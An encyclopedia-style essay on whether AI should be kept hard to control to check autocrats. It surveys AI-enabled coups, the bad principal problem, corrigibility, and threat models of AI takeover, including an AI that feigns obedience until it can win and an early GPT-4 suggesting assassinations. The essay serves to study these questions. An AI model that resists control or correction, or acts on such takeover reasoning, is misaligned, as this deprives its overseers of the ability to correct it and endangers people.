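# Deliberately keeping AI hard to control as a strategy against autocracy

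## How autocrats depend on people, and what controllable AI would change

Deliberately keeping artificial intelligence (AI) hard to control is a proposed strategy for limiting the power of autocrats. It rests on the old observation that no ruler governs alone. A dictator needs police to make arrests, clerks to collect taxes and soldiers to hold the capital, and any of these people can refuse an order, delay it, leak it or change sides. This dependence is the *human check* on a ruler's power.

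AI that did the same work and reliably obeyed could remove the check. Some writers have therefore asked whether research that makes AI obedient is partly dangerous, and whether to slow it, withhold it or do it in a different order. Almost nobody endorses the full strategy, but the problem it is meant to address affects many people. Nearly half the world's population lives under some form of non-democratic rule, according to *Authoritarian Institutions* (Egorov and Sonin, 2024).

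### Why a ruler cannot simply give orders

Economists describe delegation as a relation between a *principal*, who hands over a task, and an *agent*, who should carry it out. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) summarises the standard version, in which the principal cannot watch the agent work and has to judge by results. The *principal-agent problem* arises when the agent also has aims of his own. Shop owners have this problem with cashiers, and dictators have it with their secret police.

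Dragu and Gieczewski (2024), in *Strength in Numbers?*, put the dictator's version into a small mathematical model. The ruler gives the security service a budget B. The service spends an amount S on protecting the regime and pockets the rest, B − S, and the ruler can neither see nor punish the choice. The regime survives with probability αS, where α, a number between 0 and 1, measures the competence of the service. If the regime falls, the service loses a fraction γ of what it pocketed, while the remainder is safe, perhaps in a foreign bank. The service therefore picks S to maximise

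(B − S)(1 − γ + γαS),

and its best choice is

S* = B/2 − (1 − γ)/(2αγ), or zero where that expression is negative.

Even a service that would lose everything if the regime fell (γ = 1) spends only half its budget on protection, because spending all of it would leave nothing worth protecting. The model caps the budget at 1, so the formula gives zero if half of the loot is safe abroad (γ = 0.5), and even the most competent service does nothing for the ruler.

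The assumption that the ruler cannot punish anyone is a strong one, since real dictators often punish people. Dragu and Gieczewski reply that the true quality of a security force shows only in a rare crisis, and a ruler whose force fails then is likely to lose power before he can act on what he has learned. If he survives, he still cannot dissolve the force that keeps him in office. Egorov and Sonin caution that all such games between one dictator and one subordinate are tools for studying a regime and should not be mistaken for descriptions of one.

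Bad information makes the ruler's position worse. Subordinates who fear punishment hide failures, and Egorov and Sonin observe that dictators, almost as a rule, end up knowing very little, surrounded by people they chose for loyalty over competence. The army is a special case because it is strong enough to remove the ruler. Paine points out in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that soldiers can be disloyal either by staging a coup or by standing aside during a popular uprising.

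### Bangladesh, August 2024

The army of Bangladesh stood aside in 2024, when Sheikh Hasina had been prime minister for 15 consecutive years. She had won her latest term that January in an election that her main rivals boycotted, after thousands of opposition leaders and workers were arrested. In July, students began to protest against a quota that reserved 30 percent of public service jobs for descendants of independence fighters, and the government responded with force. According to the UN human rights office (OHCHR) report *Human Rights Violations and Abuses related to the Protests* (2025), as many as 1,400 people may have died, the vast majority of them killed by rifles and shotguns of the kinds that the security forces use.

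The army went onto the streets on 20 July. Many junior and mid-level officers disliked the work from the start, and some found quiet ways around it. One commander told his subordinates to shoot only at "miscreants", a word vague enough to let them hold their fire. At a large meeting on 3 August, several officers told the Army Chief that they did not want to shoot at their compatriots. By then, the protesters had called a march on the capital, Dhaka. Officials at a meeting at Hasina's residence late on 4 August say that the Army Chief and others reassured her that the city could be held, and agreed a plan for the army and the border guards to block the routes into the centre, by force if necessary.

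The next morning, both largely stood by. One senior official told OHCHR that the border guards let 10,000 to 15,000 protesters an hour through entry points they had orders to control. Hasina fled to India the same day.

*Bangladesh army refused to suppress protest, sealing Hasina's fate* (Paul, Kaushik and Ghoshal, 2024) gives a somewhat different account of the last night. Its army sources describe an online meeting at which the generals decided that troops would not fire on civilians to enforce the curfew. An Indian official says the Army Chief then told Hasina's office that his soldiers could not carry out the lockdown. This warning is hard to reconcile with the assurance he reportedly gave the same evening, though both may have happened, some hours apart. In both accounts, the plan failed at the point where soldiers had to carry it out.

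The refusal was partial and its motives were mixed. Police kept shooting through 5 August, when close to 400 people died, and at one site in Dhaka soldiers fired on demonstrators who posed no evident threat. Some officers apparently also had their careers in mind, since the United Nations could have excluded Bangladeshi troops from its peacekeeping missions. The human check works if enough people hold back when the ruler needs them, even if others obey and those who refuse do so partly out of self-interest. Dragu and Gieczewski recall an earlier case from October 1989, when local precincts of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, ignored an order for mass arrests.

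### Singular loyalty

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe how AI could end this dependence. They examine how a small group could seize power, in democracies as well as autocracies, and one route they identify depends on what they call singular loyalty. A leader has to earn and keep the allegiance of human staff. If he could instead have AI systems trained to put his orders first, he could replace the staff with them, post by post, until the ministry or the army consisted of systems that answered only to him.

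This needs AI far beyond what existed when the study came out in April 2025: systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as strategic planning and public administration, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. The robots would not have to replace the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when these could keep other units from intervening. Once machines can do the work, the leader can replace not only opponents but also the loyalists who helped him to power, who were the last people with any leverage over him.

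Forethought does not expect AI to be slavishly loyal by default, and it expects significant pressure to make government and military systems follow the law. But leaders have strong reasons to push for systems that are loyal to them instead, and haste would make it easier for them to succeed. In one of the study's scenarios, a military facing a dangerous rival trains its robots to obey both the law and the head of state without specifying which takes priority, and the robots carry out some illegal orders.

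If such systems had held the roads into Dhaka, the plan of 4 August could have been carried out as written, because no officer would have been there to read "miscreants" narrowly. Dragu and Gieczewski do not discuss AI, but in their model the human service never spends more than half its budget as instructed. A machine that spent the whole budget as instructed would set S equal to B, which would at least double the regime's chance of survival at any given budget.

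Such a ruler would also escape a legal check. American soldiers have a legal duty to refuse an order to assassinate a president's rival, and the risk of prosecution gives them a selfish reason to do so. A Lawfare article on "AI henchmen" notes that AI agents have no innate fear of punishment and so lack that restraint. Rulers might also come to depend less on people without any coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that states, including autocracies, have served human interests largely because they needed human participation at every level, and that AI could weaken or even reverse that link. *AI-enabled autocracy* is rule by one person or a small group that relies on obedient AI instead of human supporters.

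### What "obedient" means

Suppose an interior ministry installs an AI to manage the capital's police. It reads reports, sends out patrols, draws up arrest lists and eventually directs armed robots. The minister is its *operator*, the person who directs it in use. He tells it to clear peaceful demonstrators from a square.

*Alignment* is the degree to which an AI system's goals and conduct match those of the people or rules it should serve. Those people or rules are the *alignment target*, and which ones they should be is a separate question. If a minister orders a police AI to clear a square of demonstrators, a well-aligned AI will obey if its target is the minister but refuse if its target is a police statute that protects the demonstration. Hearing that the AI is aligned therefore tells a demonstrator very little unless he also knows its target. *Intent alignment should not be the goal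 for AGI x-risk* argues for a still broader target, the values that a society settles on democratically.

*Intent alignment*, the narrow sense of alignment, means that an AI tries to do whatever its operator wants. *Symbiosis not alignment as the goal for liberal democracies* warns that highly capable intent-aligned systems would concentrate power in their operators' hands, and that somebody would almost certainly exploit that power eventually.

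*Controllability* is how reliably the people running an AI system can make it do what they want, and stop or correct it. It usually goes together with intent alignment, but an AI can have one without the other. The police AI might try to please the minister but misread him and clear the wrong square. Or the ministry might get useful work out of an AI with aims of its own by having human officers approve every order it issues. That would be control without alignment, and the minister would still need his officers. *Control research* is technical work that makes AI more controllable, including alignment training and methods for inspecting what a model has learned.

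*Correctability*, which the technical literature often calls corrigibility, is an AI system's readiness to let those responsible for it change it or shut it down. A police AI that refused to clear the square, but let a court switch it off, would be correctable without being obedient to the minister. An off-switch can also work on a system that lacks this readiness. For autonomous weapons, Forethought suggests that engineers hard-code a remote off-switch, so that it does not depend on what the AI has learned. Such a switch makes the system more controllable even if training has left it inclined to resist, but whether it protects the demonstrators depends on who holds it.

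### A check that nobody designed

All of this works for the ruler only if the AI obeys reliably. A minister who cannot count on his police AI still has a principal-agent problem, now with the AI instead of people. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI*, an essay Tom Davidson also worked on, notes that economists and alignment researchers both ask how to get agents to try to do what we want.

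Controlling AI may be harder than controlling people, because the usual methods are suited to humans. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that rewards might not change how an AI pursues a goal, that monitoring might fail against a system that acts very fast or in unintuitive ways, and that it is unclear what a fine or social disgrace would do to a machine. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) applies the point to dictatorships, whose harshest techniques cannot frighten an AI into confessing or complying, and predicts that AI will make these regimes less secure in the longer term. That prediction assumes that the control problem stays unsolved. In *Alignment to Evil*, Tetraspace fears that authoritarians could capture a project able to solve alignment, but offers a cruder reason for hope, which is that authoritarians are stupid and the work requires precision.

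As long as methods for controlling advanced AI remain unreliable, as they are now, a cautious ruler has a reason to keep his officers. He may not easily get them back once he has dismissed them. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* notes that lost skills and sunk costs make it hard to withdraw a task from AI after it has replaced human expertise. Forethought accepts that people are less likely to attempt a coup with AI that is obviously misaligned, but this deters only a ruler who can see the misalignment. An AI might behave well for as long as it had to, and Forethought thinks a coup with such a system could well succeed for a time, until the AI seized power itself. This outcome is called *AI takeover*, meaning that AI systems gain lasting power over people against the wishes of everyone who built or ran them.

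This obstacle to AI-enabled autocracy is unintended. It exists because researchers have tried to make AI controllable and have not finished. It is also much less selective than the human check. The officers in Dhaka balked specifically at shooting at their compatriots, whereas a police AI that its makers cannot control is as likely to ignore an order to leave the square alone as an order to clear it. If such an AI protects the public, it does so mainly by making the minister hesitate to install it.

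An accidental obstacle lasts until somebody solves the problem, and nobody is responsible for it in the meantime. A deliberate strategy would require people who knew how to make AI more controllable, or could find out, to leave the work undone, keep the results to themselves, or delay the parts most useful to a ruler until other protections existed. They would share responsibility for whatever poorly controlled AI did while they waited, in democracies as well as dictatorships.

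People have given four answers to whether anyone should deliberately preserve this check. The first is to leave AI hard to control, so that autocrats still need people. The second is to solve control first, on the grounds that AI that nobody can control endangers everyone, whoever rules. The third is to build AI that is bound by laws and institutions rather than by whoever gives the orders, and many of Forethought's own remedies are along these lines. The fourth is to slow AI development as a whole, or to keep the most capable systems out of autocrats' hands.

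## The case for leaving AI hard to control

The argument for leaving AI hard to control starts from the ruler's need for people and ends with advice to researchers. No single writer makes all of it. Its parts come from several works, and in their strongest combination they form seven steps:

1. Rulers need agents to carry out their orders.
2. Human agents sometimes refuse, delay, leak or defect, and this limits what rulers attempt as well as what they achieve.
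3. AI that was both capable and controllable could do enough of this work that refusals would no longer matter.
4. AI that was capable but hard to control could not, because rulers would be afraid to depend on it or would fail to get what they wanted from it.
5. Control research is what makes capable AI controllable, and its methods work for whoever applies them.
6. Slowing control research therefore keeps the human check in place for longer.
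7. Keeping the check is worth the price, which includes more accidents, a higher risk of AI takeover and the loss of whatever good controllable AI would have done in the meantime.

The first six steps are empirical, since facts about regimes, machines or research could prove any of them false. That includes step 6, which holds only if rulers cannot get the same methods elsewhere, for example from their own laboratories. Step 7 also needs a judgement about which outcomes are worse. History supports the first two steps, and most of the others are forecasts.

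The argument is strongest when it claims only that some rulers, at critical moments, still depend on people who might refuse orders. It can allow that some officers would never mutiny and that some rulers would use unreliable machines. This check need not be permanent, since ten more years of it would give courts, parliaments and armies time to prepare. Postponing research is also easier to undo than publishing it, because nobody can withdraw a method once it is public.

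### What a human staff prevents

Staff can limit a ruler without openly refusing orders. *The alignment trap*, a 2024 essay on the forum LessWrong, gives several examples. Stalin could never be sure who was loyal to him. The Stasi's informants made mistakes and sometimes changed sides. Hitler blundered when he tried to manage military operations himself, because nobody can follow so much at once, and Soviet officials could not process information fast enough to run a whole economy. The essay argues that perfectly loyal AI that could process unlimited information would remove all these limits.

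Leaving AI hard to control would preserve the chance that officials refuse orders much better than it would preserve the old inefficiency of human staff. An AI's speed and memory come from its capability, so a ruler could benefit from both without trusting it very far. He might let a barely controllable AI sift informers' reports while relying on human officers, who could still refuse, to make the arrests.

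Refusal is an uncertain safeguard. *Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards*, another essay from the same forum, mocks the hope that an engineer ordered to build a tyrant's AI would secretly give it altruistic goals. It cites the Russian officials and oligarchs who, in March 2022, did not band together against one man even though his continued presence was going to harm them badly. This example is consistent with step 2, which is only that agents sometimes refuse. But the strategy is meant to protect the possibility of refusal, so it achieves less if refusals are rare.

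### Why the same methods serve any ruler

Step 5 is that researchers cannot choose who benefits from their work on controlling AI. *Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment methods could help censors, describes these methods as tools that can serve many goals. Engineers can use the same method to stop a chatbot from spreading hate speech or from discussing a massacre.

*Accurate Models* gives a more formal argument, which treats alignment as encoding preferences into an AI bit by bit. Fully describing a good world would take many thousands of bits, and describing a hellish one would take about as many, because the description is nearly the same with the sign reversed. Tools precise enough to produce the good world could therefore also produce the hellish one. Cruder tools could produce neither and would leave the AI with more or less random goals.

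A ruler's needs may be even easier to meet, since "Do what the minister says" is probably much simpler to specify than a police statute with all its exceptions. One reply to *The alignment trap* similarly argues that almost any workable technique for giving an AI good values would work even better for making it follow instructions. If that is right, control research could become useful to autocrats some time before anyone can build an AI that reliably respects the law.

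### The bad principal problem

Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) named this difficulty the *bad principal problem* in *Safeguarding the safeguards*. The problem is that better alignment does harm when the party the AI is aligned with has bad aims. Their report advises governments, foundations and others who fund alignment work in the public interest, and one of its examples is a totalitarian government that uses AI for mass surveillance.

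Guest and colleagues write that alignment helps such a government by making the AI system more useful and less risky to use. A footnote makes the same point as step 4, that people, including malicious principals, will be less willing to deploy an AI that is prone to catastrophic accidents. Guest and colleagues offer this as a plausible remark about incentives, without evidence of how real governments behave.

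The problem arises only when whoever controls the AI is the danger. When a company aligns a chatbot with its own rules and a customer asks for help with a bioweapon, better alignment makes the chatbot more likely to refuse. But that depends on what the rules are. OpenAI first trained GPT-4, released in 2023, to be as helpful as possible and only afterwards to be harmless. An outside tester with access to the early version found that it tried to satisfy any request. When he posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI down, it suggested assassinating leading figures in the field, with names and reasons. Nobody suggests that OpenAI meant to release that version, but a ruler with his own laboratory could leave out the second round of training.

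Guest and colleagues discuss four ways in which alignment work could backfire, roughly in order of how much harm they expect, with the bad principal problem last. They say they have not tried to justify this ranking rigorously. Another of the four problems, the *dangerous valley*, complicates any partial slowdown. The valley is a middle level of safety at which deploying a system is in the deployer's interest but too risky for society.

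### The alignment dilemma

In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) ask what follows if the fear of uncontrolled AI and the fear of obedient AI are both justified. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that surpasses humans in virtually every kind of thinking, and assume it could overpower humanity if it tried.

In one horn of the dilemma, people build AGI with goals they did not intend. Power and resources help with almost any goal, so such a system would have a reason to gather them, and disempowering humanity would stop anyone from interfering. The two philosophers take seriously the objection that an AI might have only habits triggered by particular situations, with no overriding goal. They reply that anything deserving the name AGI could plan and would therefore see the value of power. They also grant that some misaligned systems, such as those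 with goals limited in time and scope, may pose less risk than others. The strategy against autocracy depends heavily on this concession, because it needs AI that a dictator cannot control but that does not take over.

If people instead succeed in aligning AGI, it pursues the goals of whoever it is aligned with. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call this alignment target A. They argue that the AI gives no weight to the interests of people outside A, so nothing limits how far it will sacrifice them for A's aims. In the police AI example, A includes the minister and perhaps his president, but not the demonstrators on the square. Access to new technology has always been unequal, but here the people in A would control something more powerful than the rest of humanity.

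Misuse on this scale seems to require alignment, because an operator cannot carry out a plan of many steps with a system that does not reliably act on his goals. This supports step 4 better than fear alone does, since even a reckless ruler could not build a lasting dictatorship with machines that did not reliably follow his orders. But partial alignment might be enough for a single act of misuse, such as a short crackdown, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn that with very powerful AI a single act could be catastrophic.

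They nevertheless deny that the dilemma follows from the meaning of "alignment". If A included every being whose interests matter morally, no outsiders would be left to sacrifice. Alignment also comes in degrees, so an AI might be aligned enough not to seize power but too loosely aligned to carry out a tyrant's plans. Some forms of partial alignment could instead make misuse easier while doing little to prevent a takeover.

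An AI's alignment with a ruler is *static* if its goals match his today but do not change when his do, and *dynamic* if they change with his. A statically aligned AI serves him poorly because this year's orders may contradict last year's goals, but for the same reason it can become misaligned.

Whether alignment work helps would-be tyrants is therefore an empirical question, and to answer it Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung look at the techniques in use. In learning from feedback, people or another AI compare a model's answers, and training shifts the model towards the preferred ones. In representation engineering, researchers find the patterns inside a network that correspond to traits such as honesty, then insert or alter them. Anyone with enough access can use either technique to overwrite the results of earlier training. Belonging to A then offers little protection, because a government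 can force engineers to retrain the system to serve a smaller group.

An AGI determined to resist misuse might fend off attempts to use it to seize power. But safety researchers often want AI to be correctable, and a system that accepts correction from its makers may also accept it from whoever takes control from them.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that some influential alignment techniques probably raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, so in practice there is a tradeoff between preventing misuse and preventing misalignment. They call the matter necessarily speculative. Their evidence is an analysis of a few techniques as they stood in 2025, applied to a hypothetical system. It suggests that these techniques increase the risk of misuse but doesn't show by how much.

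### Autocracy weighed against takeover

The size of the effect is what step 7 turns on. Suppose that slowing control research lowers the probability of AI-enabled autocracy by x and raises the probability of AI takeover by y. Let D be the harm done by such an autocracy, T the harm done by a takeover, and C all the other costs, from accidents to delayed benefits. The strategy pays only if

xD > yT + C.

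Suppose, for illustration, that x is two percentage points, y is one, and C is negligible. The strategy is then worthwhile if AI-enabled autocracy is more than half as bad as a takeover. But if rulers deploy the hard-to-control AI anyway, x shrinks towards zero while y grows, and the strategy fails on almost any view of how bad the two outcomes are.

*AI Safety* (2024), a philosophical paper that does not deal with autocracy, describes a situation where withholding a safety measure could be right. A rock climber is certain to fall. Chalk would improve her grip, but it would also let her climb higher and fall further, so it is kinder for an onlooker not to give her any. Safety measures might likewise let an AI become more powerful before it fails. In the case of the interior ministry, control methods would let AI spread through the whole police force before a minister turned it on the public.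 The conclusion depends on the fall being certain. If the climber might reach the top, chalk could save her life. Similarly, anyone who thinks that laws and courts could restrain the minister has a reason to support control research.

Andrew Sauer reaches a different answer by giving D an enormous value. In *The case against AI alignment*, he accepts that unaligned AI would probably kill everyone, but still opposes trying to align it. An unaligned AI would be indifferent to people, whereas an aligned one could keep them alive and do whatever its masters wished with them. Copying minds into computers would remove the body's limits on torture, and since almost everyone has some group they would like to see suffer, Sauer thinks nobody can be trusted with such power. He concludes that the least horrible plausible future is one in which "Clippy", a proverbial AI, kills everyone to make paperclips.

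With D that large, even a tiny x would justify the strategy. But Sauer's reasoning applies to elected governments and well-meaning majorities as well as dictators, and it gives no weight to the human check, since his preferred outcome leaves no soldiers to refuse orders. People who object to autocracy because it takes away their freedom have little reason to prefer extinction. One commenter on the post objected that maximally cruel torture is rare, and another hoped that whoever ended up in charge would be reasonably decent. A third asked whether it would be better to argue against building more advanced AI.

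Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, also considers time, which the inequality leaves out. He thinks the fundamental danger of artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that outperforms people at almost everything, is the power it would confer, whether people or machines wielded it. One fear is that ASI would discover "recipes for ruin", cheap technologies that could end humanity. In his account, alignment work makes AI a more attractive product and so brings this power closer, while the institutions that would have to manage it fall behind. He also argues that the alignment would not last, because armies and intelligence agencies would adapt the same techniques for their own ends.

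If Nielsen is right, slowing alignment work has a benefit that does not depend on rulers being cautious, because it comes entirely from delaying powerful AI. His argument does not support the hope that uncontrollable AI will protect the public, since he considers powerful AI dangerous whether or not anyone controls it.

### Four versions of the strategy

The seven steps leave open what researchers should do. Researchers might stop control research, keep its results private, delay it until safeguards against misuse exist, or focus on the kinds that help a ruler least.

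Stopping research on AI control is the simplest option, but it has the greatest drawbacks. It would deprive rulers of better tools, but it would also deprive courts and engineers of better ways to shut down a dangerous system. Sauer effectively takes this position. *The case for stopping AI safety research* also calls for a stop, but for reasons unrelated to autocrats. It argues that fixing the failures people can see hides later ones and helps AI developers.

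Under a policy of secrecy, the research would continue but only trusted people would see the results. *The alignment trap* observes that many people in the field already want to keep AI capabilities research private, and suggests that they consider the same for alignment and safety research. Guest and colleagues propose a milder policy, in which researchers could share certain findings only with groups that work on reducing AI risks, perhaps through national AI safety institutes. The restriction is mainly meant to keep alignment work from speeding up capabilities.

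The trouble with secrecy is that somebody has to choose whom to trust. *Accurate Models* would keep a detailed understanding of AI risk from governments, the general public and most of the wealthy, and would leave the decisive choices to a small group of altruistic, philosophically educated people, probably drawn from the forum's own community. The essay admits that this sounds like a supervillain's plan. It is an awkward result for a strategy against unaccountable rule, since everyone outside the group would have about as little say as they would under a dictator.

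Delay is the least developed of the four. A commenter on Sauer's post comes close to it by insisting that humanity must solve "human alignment" before AI alignment. Nobody could say when that condition had been met, so the delay would in effect be permanent. A more practical version would set a condition that outsiders could check, such as that no single official can change the goals of a military AI. Its proponents would also have to say who does the checking in countries where the ruler appoints the inspectors.

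Redirection fits the argument best because it is meant to reduce the dangers of both takeover and autocracy. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung sketch a programme they call *worst-case AI safety*, which would look for ways to prevent a takeover without giving anyone fine-grained control over an AI's behaviour. One candidate is robustness research, which aims to keep a system's behaviour stable when it meets unfamiliar or hostile inputs and is not directly aimed at changing that behaviour. Its drawback is that nobody could correct a perfectly robust system that had started out with bad goals.

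Another candidate is work on using an AI safely even if it is trying to subvert its overseers. A reply to *The alignment trap* also describes this as less worrying than alignment research. The minister would still need officers to approve the police AI's orders, but perhaps far fewer of them, and a handful of loyal overseers is easier to find than a loyal police force. According to the reply, experiments that demonstrate what can go wrong with AI pose almost no danger, since they should make a would-be autocrat more hesitant.

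Nielsen goes further and would move effort out of the AI companies altogether. He suggests that researchers ask whether their work makes those companies more powerful or builds up governance and defences elsewhere in society, and he thinks the latter is nearly always the better contribution. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* ("p doom" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe) also favours policy work, because without regulation only cautious companies adopt new safety measures, and they fall behind reckless ones. The post adds that the money for policy should ideally not come out of research budgets.

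### Where the authors stop short

Only Sauer would abandon alignment outright because of what people might do with it, and his reason is the suffering that almost any human in control of AI would cause. None of the other writers accepts the whole argument that AI should be left hard to control because rulers need people to carry out their orders.

*The alignment trap* proposes secrecy only as something to consider, and suggests that slowing AI development might be more prudent than trying to make AI safe. Several people who replied agreed about the danger but not about secrecy. One thought giving people more control over AI was still good on balance. Another expected that AI progress would continue even without alignment techniques and end in uncontrollable AI.

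In a June 2025 postscript, Nielsen reports that a common response to his essay was to ask whether he wanted rogue superintelligence running around. He replies that he was not saying this, and that control over such systems may well be helpful and desirable, but that people mistake having control for being safe. He still believes that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely. He hopes he is wrong, and says he wishes he knew what to do instead.

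Even *Accurate Models*, which regards solved alignment in the wrong hands as worse than extinction, tells readers not to give up on alignment, because it thinks the political side of the problem can be solved too. *Position* does not call for an end to alignment research either. Guest and colleagues consider alignment work extremely valuable and expect it to be highly beneficial once funders have dealt with the problems they describe. Their main remedy for the bad principal problem is to keep powerful AI out of malicious hands. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung write that the risk of misuse is not by itself enough reason to give up on alignment. They argue that even if alignment techniques inevitably increased that risk, they might still be worth using if they reduced the risk of takeover enough. *Symbiosis not alignment as the goal for liberal democracies* and *Intent alignment should not be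 the goal for AGI x-risk* also worry about obedient AI, but would rather change what it obeys.

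## The case for solving control first

People who would solve control first mostly agree that obedient AI in a dictator's hands would be dangerous, but they deny that leaving AI hard to control would keep power with people. The strategy assumes that rulers who cannot rely on machines will still need officials, soldiers and police. That may be true while AI is weak. But an AI capable enough to replace all of them in running a country could also replace the ruler, and if nobody controlled it, nobody could make it hand power back.

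### How an uncontrolled AI could become the ruler

In the interior ministry example, an early police AI that nobody can fully control misreads reports and sends patrols to the wrong streets, so the minister keeps his officers, who can still refuse orders. Some years later he installs a much better system that plans operations, directs armed robots and, as far as anyone can tell, does what he asks. Once this system can do the officers' work, their refusals stop mattering, and its loyalty determines only whether it serves the minister's aims or its own.

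One commenter on *The alignment trap* argues that if nobody develops methods of control, AI will still consolidate power, but for itself. The commenter estimates that 90 percent of the essay applies equally to people who use AI to gain power and to AI that gains power for its own purposes. The essay warns that loyal AI would let a regime act as a single organism, but a misaligned AI could also act as one by coordinating with copies of itself.

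Almost any goal could give an AI a reason to seek power, and it could kill people without hating them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned about AI takeover, notes in *AGI Ruin* that people are made of atoms an AI could use for something else. MIRI also expects such an AI to seem friendly until it is almost certain of winning, so the minister might dismiss his officers himself because he believed the AI was obedient.

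Estimates of how likely this is differ widely. MIRI's *The Problem* calls human extinction the default outcome if governments do not halt development, and reports that MIRI's research leadership puts the probability above 90 percent without an aggressive policy response soon. The philosopher Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably. On his view, hard-to-control AI might remain a poor tool, and the strategy against autocracy would have longer to work. Both are judgements about systems that nobody had yet built.

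People could lose power without anyone seizing it. A commenter on *The alignment trap* expects AI to enlarge the economy until the part run by humans is negligible, and concludes that people would hardly be among those competing to control AI. As the commenter puts it, "Google didn't take over Gambia". Another commenter argues that dividing power among many AIs would not help, since that could end as badly for people as having one powerful AI.

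One participant who sides with the essay still expects AI to rule in the end. This participant thinks groups of people with AI will become dangerous first, because they can build up power openly and look to the average voter like more of the same, whereas an AI acting alone has to hide its strength until it can win. The participant expects AI to take control after that, and thinks human use of AI will hasten it. Another commenter gives a 70 to 85 percent chance that an AI will hold power in the long run, after some years in which people do.

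The strategy therefore depends on a period when AI is useful enough to tempt a ruler but either too weak or not inclined to replace him. Slowing control research does not prolong this period, because it does not limit how capable AI becomes. If capability kept growing while control research stood still, AI could become too powerful for courts and parliaments to restrain by the end of the years meant for strengthening them.

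### Why control would have to come first

Seth Herd, who writes about alignment on the forum LessWrong, fears both outcomes. An earlier post of his asked whether people might die even if alignment were solved. He returns to the question in *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?* (2026), a written debate with the forum member cousin_it. Herd expects the first powerful AIs to follow instructions from a small number of people.

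Herd worries about what happens once many people each own an obedient AI that can improve itself and invent new weapons. They would all be safer if everyone held back, but whoever strikes first may gain absolute power, so holding back is dangerous for anyone who doubts the others. Herd compares this to a *prisoner's dilemma* with many players and only one round. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the rest, although all would gain from cooperating. Players usually cooperate because the others can retaliate in the next round, but here there is no next round.

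Solving control would not determine who gives AI its orders. *Machines of Faithful Obedience* acknowledges this, and *Extreme power concentration* warns that reliably obedient AI could produce states more stable and totalitarian than any before them.

The case for solving control first is that most other protections against AI-enabled autocracy need an AI that responds to somebody. A court order to shut down a ministry's police AI works only if the AI can be shut down. A law requiring that AI to respect the right of assembly works only if there is a technique for making the AI follow it. People who have such techniques but live under a bad government still have a political problem, though people have sometimes solved such problems. Without the techniques, even a good government could not use a highly capable AI safely.

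If control is solved first, the minister might be the first to benefit. He can use an obedient police AI to keep the courts from ever being ready for it. Solving control first makes sense only if a human autocracy would be less bad than an AI takeover, or would at least leave more room for repair. Many people on the forum have assumed this, but not everyone agrees.

### Davidson's comparison

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's study of AI-enabled coups, posted rough notes in January 2025 questioning the usual view that an AI takeover would be worse than a human one. The revised version, Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, compares a human who uses AI to take over the world with an AI that takes over for itself. Davidson leans towards thinking that the AI would be less bad.

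He first compares the average person with the average AI. Evolution and much of ordinary life have rewarded people for being selfish whenever they can get away with it, while developers reward AI for being helpful and kind. Developers can also watch an AI's behaviour, and even its thinking, far more closely than a society can watch its members. He finds current models more patient, honest and selfless than people, and expects future ones to meet human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human would.

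Whoever seizes the world is unlikely to be average, however. Davidson thinks that human values vary within fairly familiar limits, while nobody knows much about what future AIs will value. The wider spread of possible AI values matters when we compare only the people and AIs that take over. Suppose, for illustration, that people's values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, where higher scores are better. The values an AI might turn out to have follow another bell curve, with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, and anyone who scores below −2 seizes power. About 2 percent of people would then seize power, with an average score of −2.4, compared with 16 percent of AIs, with an average of −3.6. Although the average AI in this example has better values than the average person, the AIs that take over have worse values, on average, than the people who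 do.

Davidson thinks this picture is too simple, because whether an AI seizes power depends mainly on how willing it is to cooperate, obey the law and accept correction, and only partly on how good its long-term goals are. An AI might take over because it wanted to do good and saw people as an obstacle, so a takeover would be strong evidence that training for correctability had failed but only moderate evidence that the AI had bad values. He also doubts that AI would care about anything truly alien, because he expects humans and machines to divide the world into similar concepts. Still, he thinks selection is a reason to worry more about AI than the averages alone would justify.

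Selection may be just as harsh among humans. The people who try to take over the world are likely to have what psychologists call *dark triad* traits: narcissism, psychopathy and a readiness to manipulate others. Davidson allows that such a person might behave better after winning, since much bad behaviour is a means to power. But people can also be sadistic or vengeful. An AI with strange goals would have no reason to torment anyone, and its developers would try not to reward cruelty.

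His other main consideration is competence, which he calls a very big deal. An AI able to take over the world would have to be extremely intelligent, so he expects it to avoid enormous mistakes, for instance in responding to threats. A human ruler could easily make such mistakes. He admits, though, that a ruler who followed good AI advice could do equally well.

Davidson's most serious doubt about his own conclusion concerns how AI will be trained. He expects developers to run out of internet text and to train AI more on practical tasks that software can score. This would reward an AI for using resources well and for doing only what the task strictly requires, and much less for kindness. If an AI with such drives took over, it might use most of the future for something almost worthless to people. How much kindness an AI learns could depend on its occupation. AIs in counselling or care might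 get plenty of practice at being kind, while those in logistics or manufacturing might get little, and a police AI trained mostly on simulated crowd control would be likely to rule badly.

This comparison is difficult to use as an argument for keeping AI hard to control. Davidson thinks well of AI because developers work hard to make it good, and that work is alignment research. Withholding the research would remove his main reason for expecting AI rule to be tolerable. His ranking fits only a narrower policy, in which researchers would keep teaching AI good values but withhold whatever makes it obey a particular person. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung found that current techniques can serve either purpose, so it is doubtful that anyone could carry out such a policy.

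### What the critics replied

Forum readers raised several substantial objections to the original notes, *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025). One came away believing the opposite of what Davidson leans towards, and recalled that others on the forum had previously concluded that human takeover was probably better.

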